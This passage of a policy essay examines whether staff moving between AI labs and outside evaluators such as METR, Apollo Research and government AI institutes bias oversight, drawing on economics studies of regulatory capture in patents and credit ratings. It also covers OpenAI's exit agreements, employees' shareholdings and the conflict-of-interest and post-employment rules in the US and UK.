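If ties to labs make proposals milder, we would expect people without those ties to have asked for more in the same years, and some did. The professors Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell supported the 2023 letter calling for a pause in AI development, but Elon Musk was the only AI company leader to sign it, according to *What open letters have been written about AI safety?*. Two months later, the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The statement, which TIME printed in full, contained no specific rules.

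The Center for AI Safety, the nonprofit that released that statement, later helped draft SB 1047, a California bill that would have created an oversight board, required safety tests and made companies legally liable for certain harms. The bill was much tougher than the statement, which lab leaders could sign easily. The difference probably had more to do with the purpose of each text than with anyone's friendships.

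Other outsiders were less strict than the network argument implies. Thomas Larsen of the Center for AI Policy, who is not known to have worked at a frontier lab, published his plan, *Policy ideas for mitigating AI risk* (Larsen, 2023), in the same month as the first scaling policy. He did not call for an immediate pause and thought one would help only if governments used the time to set up lasting controls. He wanted those controls to include better visibility into AI development. His plan relied more on government than METR's did, but so did the paper that Leung had helped write at OpenAI.

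People with ties to the labs have also called for a halt. In 2023 Ian Hogarth, who had invested in Anthropic, described stopping the race to "godlike" AI as a crucial priority, and some lab employees signed the 2025 call for a ban on superintelligence.

On this evidence, ties to labs are a poor guide to whether someone will support government regulation, but may be a better guide to what they choose to work on first. Christiano and Karnofsky wanted regulation but put much of their effort into a voluntary scheme, where their lab contacts were very useful. People without such contacts had less to gain from that approach and more reason to try legislators or the public. Lab ties could have influenced the norm in this way without changing anyone's opinion of what would be ideal.

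METR's later work fits this reading, since its staff were willing to work on compulsory rules and to criticise an approach that labs found convenient. In October 2024 METR sent the Commerce Department suggestions about a proposed rule that would require AI developers to report on their models. In January 2025 it argued that testing models before release was not an adequate way to manage their risks.

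### Comparisons that could settle the question

The most useful evidence would be METR's 2023 drafts and the comments it received from Anthropic and others. If METR removed a demand after someone at a lab explained why it could not work, and independent engineers agreed, that would support the expertise argument. If it removed demands that were feasible but expensive, or never considered licensing and liability, the network argument would look much stronger. METR's page still links to its original version, so anyone can at least check how the public text changed after readers complained.

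A wider study could collect proposals from 2020 to 2026 and compare authors who gave similar estimates of the danger and wrote around the same time. It would need to record which of them had worked at labs, which had close friends or relatives there, and which had neither tie but belonged to the same community. It would also need to separate what each person considered ideal from what they campaigned for, since Karnofsky would otherwise count as a supporter of both a global pause and a voluntary policy.

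Following the same people as they change jobs would help separate belief from influence. Researchers would need detailed proposals from before and after each move, written by several people who joined labs and several who left. Karnofsky is the best-documented case so far, but he was already married to Anthropic's president when he wrote the first of his two essays.

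## Studies of staff moves between overseers and firms in finance and patents

Economists have compared the decisions of patent examiners, credit-rating analysts and government lawyers with the jobs they took later. These overseers make many decisions that outsiders can look up. Nobody has done the same for AI evaluators and their findings. The economists' results conflict. Some overseers are lenient toward a likely employer, while others are tougher or more accurate than their colleagues and get hired for it.

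### Why a job offer could push either way

Much of the theory comes from work that Ernesto Dal Bó surveyed in a 2006 review of regulatory capture. Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, draw on that review to define capture as a policy that harms the public interest and that industry influence caused. By this definition, a favour to a future employer counts as capture only if it also harms the public.

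Economists have two views of how the prospect of a job at a firm affects an overseer. The "quid pro quo" view is that firms hire overseers in return for favours, so an overseer who wants such a job will be lenient. The "human capital" view is that firms hire overseers for their expertise, so an overseer who wants such a job will work harder and try to demonstrate that expertise, perhaps by being tough.

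Kempf (2017), in *The Job Rating Game*, models the human capital view. An analyst at a credit-rating agency chooses how much effort, e, to make. The accuracy of the analyst's ratings is y = αe + ε, where α is ability and ε is luck. An investment bank hires everyone whose accuracy is above some standard, so the analyst's chance of getting a job there is p(e). If ΔU is what the analyst gains from the job and C(e) is the burden of effort, the analyst works harder until C′(e) = p′(e)ΔU, where a little more effort adds as much burden as expected gain. A bigger pay gap between the agency and the bank raises ΔU, so the analyst works harder.

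The model assumes that the bank hires for accuracy. If the bank hired for favours instead, the same reasoning would predict more favours, even without a bargain. De Chiara and Schwarz (2023), in *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture*, point out that a bribe needs an explicit agreement, but an overseer can learn what a firm rewards by watching whom it has hired. This leaves no incriminating evidence.

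### Patent examiners and the law firms that hired them

The strongest evidence of leniency comes from the US patent office. In *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018) linked just over a million patent applications to the examiners who decided them, and then to the law firms that later hired some of those examiners. The office assigns applications roughly at random within each specialist unit, so examiners can't pick easy cases from a favourite firm.

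Tabakovic and Wollmann found that patent examiners who later joined a law firm had granted that firm 12.6% to 17.6% more patents than they granted other firms. The gap was at the lower end of this range after they accounted for generous examiners and for firms with unusually strong applications.

They also found signs that job prospects caused the leniency. The examiners were lenient, though less so, towards other firms in their eventual employer's ZIP code, which might also have offered them a job. The gap averaged 16 percentage points in years of strong job growth and 7.4 in weak years. Examiners who later left were more lenient towards firms near their old universities, where they were more likely to end up working. Examiners who stayed at the office showed no such pattern.

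Patents that examiners granted to their future employers received 21% to 27% fewer citations from later patents. Fewer citations are a common sign of lower quality, so the public probably lost something from these grants.

The main weakness is that patent examination is an unusual job, in which even junior examiners have great discretion because their supervisors' reviews are mostly a formality. Tabakovic and Wollmann also can't tell deliberate favours from ordinary reluctance to annoy a future boss, though both would have the same effect on patents.

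### Credit-rating analysts

Jess Cornaggia, Kimberly Cornaggia and Han Xia found a similar effect among analysts who left rating agencies for firms they had rated. In *Revolving Doors on Wall Street* (2016), they compared these analysts' ratings with those of other agencies, which should also have noticed any real improvement in a firm's finances. The analysts inflated their future employers' ratings before they moved, but not those of other firms they covered. Tabakovic and Wollmann put this modest effect at about a tenth of a standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely ratings vary.

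Kempf objected that looking only at analysts who joined a firm they had rated leaves out most of the job market. She followed 245 analysts at the rating agency Moody's who worked on 24,406 ratings of securitised debt (bundles of loans sold to investors) between 2000 and 2009. Kempf (2019) reports in her summary of the final paper that 27% of the analysts later joined a prestigious investment bank whose deals Moody's rated, but only 13% joined one whose deals they had rated themselves.

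She measured accuracy mainly by how far a separate Moody's team later had to correct each rating. Analysts who were one standard deviation more accurate than colleagues rating similar products were 78% more likely to get a job at one of these banks. The prospect of a job also seemed to make analysts more accurate. When an analyst's chance of being hired rose by one standard deviation, accuracy improved by an estimated 38% to 44%.

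Kempf found evidence of favouritism in the same data. Optimistic analysts were no more likely to get a bank job overall, but analysts who were optimistic about a particular bank's deals were more likely to join that bank. According to ProMarket's coverage of her research, the quality of analysts' ratings of their future employers declined during their last year at Moody's.

She compared analysts with colleagues at the same agency, so she couldn't detect leniency that all of them shared. Rating agencies badly overrated securitised debt before the 2008 financial crisis, and an analyst could have been the most accurate at their agency and still far too optimistic. This limitation matters for AI because cultural capture affects a whole group at once and would produce this kind of shared leniency.

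### Government lawyers and bank regulators

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) polices financial markets, and its lawyers often leave for private firms that defend companies against it. For *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (2015), Ed deHaan and colleagues traced the careers of 336 SEC lawyers who worked on 284 civil cases about false accounting between 1990 and 2007. They concluded that the evidence mostly supported the human capital view, with some signs of lawyers seeking favour. Tabakovic and Wollmann summarise the study as finding that the private firms hired the harsher prosecutors.

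The study covers only cases that reached court. JD Supra's *Breaking Study Confirms What I Think* welcomed its findings but noted that it left out the long enforcement process before litigation. A lawyer who wanted to do a company a favour could quietly drop the case at that stage. Kempf raised another problem, that nobody knows how harsh an SEC lawyer ought to be. A tougher lawyer isn't necessarily a better one, so lawyers' work is harder to judge than credit ratings, which investors eventually find out were right or wrong. Cox and Thomas (2019), in *Revolving Elites*, judged the research on SEC staff inconclusive.

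The evidence on bank regulators is consistent with the SEC study. Kempf reports that David Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi (2014) found that lenient regulators had worse job prospects in finance. But Tabakovic and Wollmann note that research of this kind relied on differences between states or over time. It therefore can't show whether a particular regulator was lenient toward the bank that later hired them.

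Sophie Shive and Margaret Forster (2016) found that financial firms took significantly less risk after hiring a former regulator, which suggests that the firms wanted expertise in managing risk. However, a firm might hire a former regulator because it has already decided to be more careful. We can also infer little from the result about how the regulators behaved in office.

Emery and Faccio's *Exposing the Revolving Door in Executive Branch Agencies* examined the careers of 420,153 people in top corporate jobs. It found that firms were more likely to win government contracts after appointing a regulator who had left an agency within the previous two years. These hires may have had useful contacts, or may simply have known how to write a good bid.

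### What seems to decide the result

Kempf noticed that the answer depends on whether researchers look at an overseer's dealings with the particular firm that later hired them.

| Study | Overseers | Looked at dealings with the later employer? | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tabakovic and Wollmann | Patent examiners | Yes | Lenient to the later employer |
| *Revolving Doors on Wall Street* | Credit-rating analysts | Yes | Lenient to the later employer |
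| Kempf | Credit-rating analysts | Yes, and at overall performance | More accurate overall, but some favours to the later employer |
| *The Revolving Door and the SEC’s Enforcement Outcomes* | SEC lawyers | No | Mostly tougher |
| Lucca, Seru and Trebbi | Bank regulators | No | Lenient regulators had worse job prospects |

This reading resolves much of the conflict, because the same person can be rigorous in general and lenient toward one firm. Tabakovic and Wollmann also saw this among patent examiners. Patents granted by examiners who later left received 6% to 9% more citations than those granted by their colleagues, except when the applicant was a future or likely employer.

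The new employer's needs probably matter too. A law firm that defends companies against the SEC wants someone who wins in court, and it was not the defendant in that person's earlier cases. A patent law firm benefits directly each time an examiner approves one of its applications. So toughness should help an official get hired when it demonstrates a skill the firm can use, and leniency should help when the firm itself is under examination.

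### What researchers have measured in AI

The closest study of AI is by Wei and colleagues, who held 17 interviews in January and February 2024 to ask which channels companies were using to influence AI policy. The interviewees were congressional staff, academics and people at think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation, mostly in the United States. The researchers did not approach anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose AI.

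| Channel | Interviews out of 17 |
|---|---|
| Agenda-setting: steering which problems and solutions policymakers consider | 15 |
| Advocacy, including lobbying and private meetings | 13 |
| Influence over academics | 10 |
| Controlling what information policymakers get | 9 |
| Technical or social status | 7 |
| Influence over the media | 7 |
| Donations and gifts | 4 |
| Obstructing procedures | 1 |
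| Flooding policymakers with information | 1 |

The revolving door came up in fewer interviews than any of the six most common channels. The experts disagreed about how much it mattered. In two interviews they said it was not yet a major issue, while others expected it to become one once governments began to enforce AI rules. One interviewee compared AI to nuclear energy in the 1950s, because most credible experts had ties to the industry or would look for a job there after government.

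Most of their examples concerned politics rather than testing. Cédric O, a former French minister, co-founded the AI company Mistral and then lobbied for a provision that would have exempted the company from requirements in the EU's AI Act. A top aide to Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, went to work for Microsoft, which became the only company with two representatives at Schumer's first forum on AI.

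Some of what Wei and colleagues heard on other topics is also relevant to lab-trained staff. A former congressional aide said that offices with more technical expertise were sometimes less likely to choose the most extreme forms of regulation. This could mean that expertise prevents bad rules, or that it brings in the industry's view of what is reasonable. Experts also worried that company policies such as Anthropic's responsible scaling policy could set the agenda for regulation. But nobody suggested that regulators identified with the AI industry, though researchers have found such identification in finance. Most of the experts did not think that US policy on general-purpose AI had been captured.

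The interviews are evidence of what informed people believed in early 2024, when the British and American institutes were only months old. Seventeen interviews can't show how common a channel is, let alone whether it changed a decision. Experts may also mention lobbying more often than friendships because lobbying leaves public records.

For *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026), Birhane, Angius and colleagues read 100 news articles and found ten instances of the revolving door: six in the United States, three in Britain and one in France. Four involved officials who still owned a stake in a company while in office.

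These numbers depend heavily on which articles the researchers chose. The revolving door appeared in 24% of the 25 articles from the researchers' own collection, but in 5% of the 75 Reuters articles they found through a systematic search. Birhane and colleagues say they did not try to measure how much capture occurs, and they did not compare officials' decisions before and after a move.

*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* examined a different channel of influence: 2,664 public comments on possible US rules for AI. For comments of the same length, businesses supplied less evidence than other groups, which counts against the idea that companies dominate this process by overwhelming officials with technical material. But comments are the most public part of rule-making, and a company that employs an official's former colleague has less need to submit one.

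### How far the results apply to AI evaluators

AI evaluators can do less for a prospective employer than patent examiners can. An examiner can grant a law firm's client a valuable patent, whereas METR can't stop Anthropic from releasing a model. Evaluators also usually write reports in teams, which makes it harder for one person to do a favour and easier for a colleague to object. The effect is therefore probably weaker in AI, although an evaluator can still soften the wording of a finding.

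The small number of labs, however, is a reason to expect leniency. Kempf was reassured that Moody's analysts were almost four times as likely to join a bank whose products they weren't rating as one whose products they were, so they had more to gain from a general reputation for accuracy than from pleasing one bank. An evaluator who tests models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind lacks comparable options, because almost any job at a frontier lab would be with a company whose models the evaluator's organisation has examined. Researchers found leniency in this situation in patents and credit ratings.

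Favours are probably more likely in reviews of labs' risk reports than in technical tests, because the reviews are much harder to check. If a tester breaks a model's safeguards, the lab can reproduce the attack and see how good the tester is, so the human capital view should apply. If a reviewer judges that the risk of catastrophe is low, it is hard to tell whether they are right, because a catastrophe may not happen even if the risk is high. A reviewer who hopes to join a lab would therefore gain little by being right, and might gain something by being agreeable.

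The finance studies mostly treat a new job as a reward, which is a poor fit for people in AI safety who move out of conviction. In their patent study, Tabakovic and Wollmann worried that an examiner who liked Google might approve its patents and later go to work there, without any thought of a reward. They thought this unlikely to explain their results because nearly all the examiners joined law firms, about which people seldom have such strong feelings. This explanation would be much harder to rule out in a similar study of AI evaluators, because people do have strong feelings about Anthropic and OpenAI.

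All the main studies follow people who moved from the overseer to the industry, so they provide little evidence about people such as Geoffrey Irving and Joe Benton, who moved the other way. Research on lobbyists is more relevant because it examines the value of old relationships. Kempf interprets it as showing that clients pay lobbyists more for their contacts than for their expertise. The comparison is limited, though, because evaluators are supposed to judge their former colleagues rather than sell access to them.

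Even a well-designed study of AI evaluators would have very little data. METR and the UK institute's technical staff together have roughly 135 people. If they joined labs they had examined at the same rate as Kempf's analysts joined banks they had rated, only about 18 would move. Tabakovic and Wollmann had a million decisions to compare, while METR has published only a handful of reviews of Anthropic's risk reports.

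The comparison between rating agencies would be the easiest method to copy. If the UK institute and METR judged the same model on the same question, and someone from one of them later joined the lab that made it, a researcher could check whether that person's organisation had been more lenient than the other. The outside bodies would have to deliberately examine the same questions more often, since evaluators in OpenAI's pilot have mostly taken on different ones.

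The findings also suggest that cooling-off periods could reduce analysts' effort. Kempf thought a ban on joining firms an analyst had recently rated would reduce effort less than a ban on joining any bank. But with so few frontier labs, an evaluator who has tested all their models would find the narrow ban almost as restrictive as the broad one.

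## Exit agreements, personal shareholdings and conflict-of-interest rules

Someone who leaves a lab may still own shares in it and may have signed contracts that limit what they can say about it. Rules can address these ties more easily than friendship or a shared outlook, because people can declare their shares, sell them, or avoid work that affects the shares' value.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

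In May 2024, news reports revealed that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign a general release that included a promise not to criticise the company. Anyone who refused risked losing their vested shares, which were part of the pay they had already earned by staying long enough. OpenAI did not offer extra money for signing.

Beth Barnes signed the release when she left OpenAI, and then built an organisation that sometimes has to publish unwelcome findings about OpenAI. Read strictly, the release might have barred her from publishing those findings. In a 2024 forum comment, Barnes recalled assuming that OpenAI couldn't possibly mean to sue people for saying true and reasonable things. She later understood from legal advice that the whole agreement was unlikely to be enforceable.

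She didn't think the fear of losing money had ever affected her decisions. But signing had probably influenced her, because she wanted a reputation for keeping her agreements so that labs would trust her with confidential information. An evaluator needs that trust to get access, so even a promise that no court would enforce can make its staff more cautious.

OpenAI later told Barnes by email that it would release her from the promise not to criticise it and from a non-solicitation clause. Non-solicitation clauses usually stop people from recruiting former colleagues, which could be awkward for the head of an evaluator that is short of staff. OpenAI released some other people from the entire agreement, but not Barnes. She was unsure whether the email had any legal force, because the agreement required both sides to sign any change.

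### What former employees still cannot say

OpenAI did not withdraw its confidentiality agreements, which Barnes thought were a bigger obstacle to criticism than promises not to criticise the company. The agreements prevent a former employee from revealing, for example, that a team skipped a safety test, with or without such a promise. The promise made a difference only to criticism based on public information, such as a complaint about a published safety report.

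Barnes also thought labs had informal ways to discourage criticism. A lab might become less keen to work with a critic, enforce its confidentiality rules more strictly, or make life harder for the critic's friends who still worked there. OpenAI can fire a critic's former colleagues, and the dismissals of October 2026 probably increased the fear that it would, whatever the real reasons for them.

The evaluators also limit what their own staff say, because they want people to see them as neutral experts rather than campaigners. METR tells its staff not to use non-public information when commenting on labs. They may point out that a company's safety policy lacks something METR recommends, but outside official publications they should avoid sweeping claims, such as that no lab's model is close to being able to do a certain task. New staff practise handling sensitive questions in mock interviews.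 A recruit from a lab therefore has to follow both the lab's confidentiality rules and the evaluator's.

Barnes wanted labs to protect employees who report safety concerns, even if doing so means disclosing confidential information. She also liked the idea of a lab marking some of its public statements and letting employees anonymously add public caveats or contradictions to them. She thought a promise to pause development would be an excellent statement to mark. If Anthropic had done this with its own pause promise, outsiders might have learned before 2026 whether its staff expected the company to keep it.

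### Barnes's OpenAI shares

Barnes sold all her OpenAI shares in 2023 to reduce any real or apparent conflict with METR's work. She would have sold earlier, but OpenAI was private and its staff could sell only occasionally. OpenAI also refused to let her donate the shares, give them to another employee, or put them in a donor-advised fund (an account for future gifts to charity). In September 2021 she had made a legally binding pledge to give away 80% of any OpenAI shares she held.

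She therefore still owned OpenAI shares when her project's informal work with the company led to its first safety tests. The pledge reduced what she could personally gain to a fifth of the shares' value. She still had a conflict, because donors usually want the causes they support to get more money. But she made the pledge before she left OpenAI and seems to have sold when she could. To do much more, she would have had to stay away from OpenAI's models or find a way to return the shares.

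### Carlsmith's decision to accept Anthropic shares

Joe Carlsmith faced a similar choice when he moved to Anthropic. One reader thought someone helping decide how Claude should behave ought to make sure he wouldn't lose a lot of money if he concluded the model was unsafe.

Carlsmith agreed that the conflict was real. Employees who own shares lose money when the company chooses safety over profit, and they could lose a great deal if it dropped out of the race to build more powerful AI. But he didn't want to turn down so much money casually. He could donate some of it, and he also cared about his own security and freedom, funding his projects, helping his family and perhaps having children. He decided to accept the shares for now, and to sell them or give them up if he decided the conflict was too serious. He also planned to arrange his finances so that he could comfortably leave Anthropic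 or see its shares fall.

He was less sure what the general rule should be. A lab could pay all its staff in cash, or pay only its safety staff in cash while keeping their total pay the same. If it did neither, safety researchers who refused shares would take a very large pay cut, and some good people might work on making models more powerful instead.

An Anthropic employee argued that his shares affected his judgement very little compared with his friends, colleagues and secure, high-status job. He guessed that deciding to live in Berkeley or San Francisco affected a person's views on these questions at least ten times as much as the shares did. One reader replied that people don't notice everything that influences them. Another thought that if friends also bias people, a careful person should refuse the shares and also plan how to resist their friends' influence.

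The third reader has the better argument, at least for outside bodies. Nobody has measured either effect, but an evaluator can reasonably ask a recruit to sell shares, though not to give up their friends. Shares may even be useful inside a lab, where an employee who calls for an expensive delay can point out that they will lose money too. An outside body doesn't get this benefit, because the public can't easily tell which findings would hurt a company's share price.

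### After Anthropic's flotation

The Associated Press reported that Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026 at $83 a share. This will make it much easier for former employees to sell their shares, though perhaps not immediately. After going public, companies usually stop staff and early investors from selling, often for about six months. If that applies to Anthropic's former employees, some will have to wait until about May 2027.

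Once recruits are free to sell their shares, they can no longer give Barnes's reason for keeping them. An evaluator could reasonably require new recruits to sell within a few weeks, which would have been impossible for most of them a year earlier. Some would face a large tax bill, but they would eventually have to pay much of it anyway unless they gave the shares away.

US law forbids trading on important information that a company has not made public. If a former Anthropic employee joins an evaluator, keeps her shares and then learns something alarming through access to Anthropic's confidential information, she may be unable to sell them until the information comes out, leaving her with a conflict of interest when it matters most. She should therefore sell her shares before she starts the assessment, or not take part in it. METR already warns its staff against betting on public prediction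 markets about topics on which they may have inside knowledge.

### Rules on shares and former employers

The two evaluators' published rules differ most in how they treat people with a financial interest. METR discloses any conflict it can't remove. Apollo Research has a stricter rule in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), and recuses anyone it considers to have a financial interest in a company from that company's evaluation.

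Apollo's rule is easier to apply and harder to make exceptions to. METR's lets readers see the conflict and decide how much it matters. Universities often take an approach closer to METR's. Under MIT's *Financial Conflicts of Interest in Research Policy*, for example, researchers disclose certain interests, and the university decides whether there is a conflict. Some conflicts must be eliminated, but MIT can often manage the others so that the research can continue.

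Section 208 of the federal criminal code makes it a crime for officials at the US centre to take a substantial part in a matter that would directly and predictably affect their own finances, or those of a spouse or minor child. Officials who own shares in an affected company can sell them, stay out of the matter or ask for a waiver. Ethics regulations have long exempted holdings of up to $15,000 in total, but only in publicly traded companies. Anthropic's flotation therefore made it slightly easier for an official to keep a few of its shares.

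Under a separate federal rule, officials should normally stay out of specific matters involving a former employer for a year after leaving it if a reasonable person would doubt their impartiality. The official's agency can make an exception, so this rule alone would not necessarily have kept Collin Burns out of the US centre.

British civil servants must declare shares they could profit from through their official position, and must follow their department's instructions about keeping or selling them. This gives departments more discretion than the American rule does, and the public may never learn how they used it. The best-known case at the UK institute, Ian Hogarth's sale of his Anthropic stake, became public partly because he was a prominent investor.

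An engineer who sold her lab shares last week could pass Apollo's published test, even if she had spent five years at the lab and her closest friends still worked there. The American one-year rule at least accounts for recent employment, which can affect people's judgement even when they no longer have a financial stake.

### Rules on jobs after government

Under US law, former officials can usually take a job at a company they dealt with in office. However, they may never try to influence the government on the company's behalf in a specific matter, such as a contract, that they substantially worked on as officials. Senior officials also have to wait a year before contacting their old department on behalf of a new employer. Elizabeth Kelly could therefore join Anthropic, but probably could not argue its side in a dispute over the testing agreement she had overseen. These rules mostly restrict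 contact with the government, so a former official can often advise the company internally.

The British rules can also restrict what a former minister or official tells the company. Rishi Sunak, who launched the UK institute as Prime Minister, became a paid, part-time senior adviser to Anthropic after leaving office. The Advisory Committee on Business Appointments' *Advice Letter* (2025) set these conditions:

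| Restriction on Sunak | How long it lasted |
|---|---|
| No use of privileged information from his time as a minister | No time limit |
| No lobbying of the UK government for Anthropic, and no use of his contacts to help it | Two years from leaving office |
| No advice on bids or contracts with the UK government | Two years from leaving office |
| Advice only on strategy, economics and geopolitics, and only where this did not conflict with his time as Prime Minister | Two years from leaving office |
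| No starting any contact with the UK government for Anthropic | Two years from leaving office |

The committee decided that nobody could reasonably see Sunak's job at Anthropic as a reward. He had met the company only once in a small group, at a round table in May 2023 that Dario Amodei attended, and the Cabinet Office knew of no decision he had made specifically about it. This is reassuring about a direct favour, but the committee accepted that some of his policies could have helped companies like Anthropic in general. A check of this kind can't show whether an official favoured a whole industry.

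The committee was more worried about access. It thought that if Sunak contacted the government for Anthropic at all, people would inevitably see this as lobbying. Anthropic promised that other staff would deal with the government and said it had internal procedures to make sure everyone followed the conditions. Sunak said he would give his pay to the Richmond Project, a charity he and his wife founded.

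Most of the restrictions lasted two years from July 2024, when Sunak left office, so they had only about nine months left when the committee published its advice in October 2025. They ended in July 2026, and these conditions no longer prevent him from contacting ministers for Anthropic, but a separate parliamentary rule bans him from paid lobbying while he is an MP. He must still keep privileged information to himself.

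Anthropic also hired Sunak's former chief of staff, Liam Booth-Smith, to work on external affairs. The Advisory Committee on Business Appointments advised in its *Advice Letter* that he should have no direct engagement with the British government on Anthropic's behalf, but allowed him to respond if the government contacted him first. This is a serious restriction on someone in external affairs, but it leaves a gap because a minister who knows him can still initiate contact.

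The Civil Service Commission now advises former civil servants under the same system. Its *Advice Letter Michael Potter Advisory Board Member UKAI* (2026), about a job at an AI trade body, told Potter that he was personally responsible for following the rules and would need new advice if his role changed. Potter and UKAI had confirmed that they would comply. In this case and Sunak's, the system relied heavily on promises from the people and organisations it was meant to restrain.

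### A researcher with unsold shares

Suppose a researcher leaves Anthropic in October 2026 with 20,000 shares, worth $1.66 million at the offer price. She joins an outside body in December. In January, her manager asks her to help judge whether Anthropic's latest risk report is sound, but she can't sell her shares until May. If an alarming review made the share price fall 10% from the offer price, she would lose $166,000.

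| Her new employer | Could she work on the review in January? | Could she work on it after selling in May? |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Only if METR thought it could manage the conflict, and it would disclose whatever remained | Probably, with disclosure if METR still saw a conflict |
| Apollo Research | No | Yes, under its published norms |
| US centre | No, without a waiver | Not normally before October 2027, unless the centre made an exception |
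| UK institute | Only if officials allowed it after she declared the shares | Officials would decide |

METR would probably keep her off the review in January, since it has other people who could do the work and a reader would find $1.66 million hard to ignore. If the review meant working inside Anthropic, the company's terms would also be a problem, because Anthropic says its evaluators shouldn't hold its shares.

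If her manager asked her to review OpenAI instead, she would still have a conflict, because a harsh report on OpenAI could make Anthropic's shares more valuable. Apollo's rule wouldn't clearly cover this, because she has no financial interest in the company under evaluation. Section 208 might cover it at the US centre, where lawyers would ask whether the work was likely to affect her finances directly.

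She might also want to return to Anthropic a year later. After a job at the US centre, she could return but couldn't argue Anthropic's case to the government in the same review. After a job at the UK institute, she might need permission and have to accept conditions like Sunak's, depending on her seniority and work. Apollo's published norms include no waiting period for staff who leave for a lab, though OpenAI's protocols for its pilot cover cooling-off periods.

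### The cost of strict rules

An outside body would lose little expertise by adopting a strict rule on shares. Recruits keep their knowledge when they sell their shares, and those who can't sell yet can work on something else for a few months. Some recruits might refuse to join if they had to sell shares they expected to rise, but an evaluator may not want those people reviewing the company anyway.

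Cooling-off periods have a bigger drawback, because they keep people away from the work they know best. METR says it needs staff who might otherwise work at labs, since the labs' arguments about safety increasingly depend on details of how they trained their models. A former Anthropic researcher who has to wait a year before assessing Anthropic will lose much of her advantage, because methods change fast. Few people at METR are known to have worked at a lab, so a long wait for two or three of them could leave a review team with nobody who has worked at the company under review.

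An evaluator could still work under strict rules. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) describes hires from PhD programmes and from among METR's own contractors, and a rule about former lab staff would not affect most such hires. The rule would mainly affect reviews of a lab's safety claims and investigations of its training.

Restrictions on where staff can work next could put off more people, including those who have never worked at a lab. Many technical jobs at the UK institute last 24 months, so a two-year ban on joining a lab afterwards would last as long as the job. Few young researchers would accept such a ban unless they were paid during it.

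A narrower rule could keep most of the expertise. Someone who had recently left Anthropic could advise a review team, as far as her confidentiality agreement allowed, while people with no tie to the company wrote the conclusions. The team would still hear her view of her former colleagues but could disagree with it, and the report could state when she left and whether she still owned Anthropic shares.
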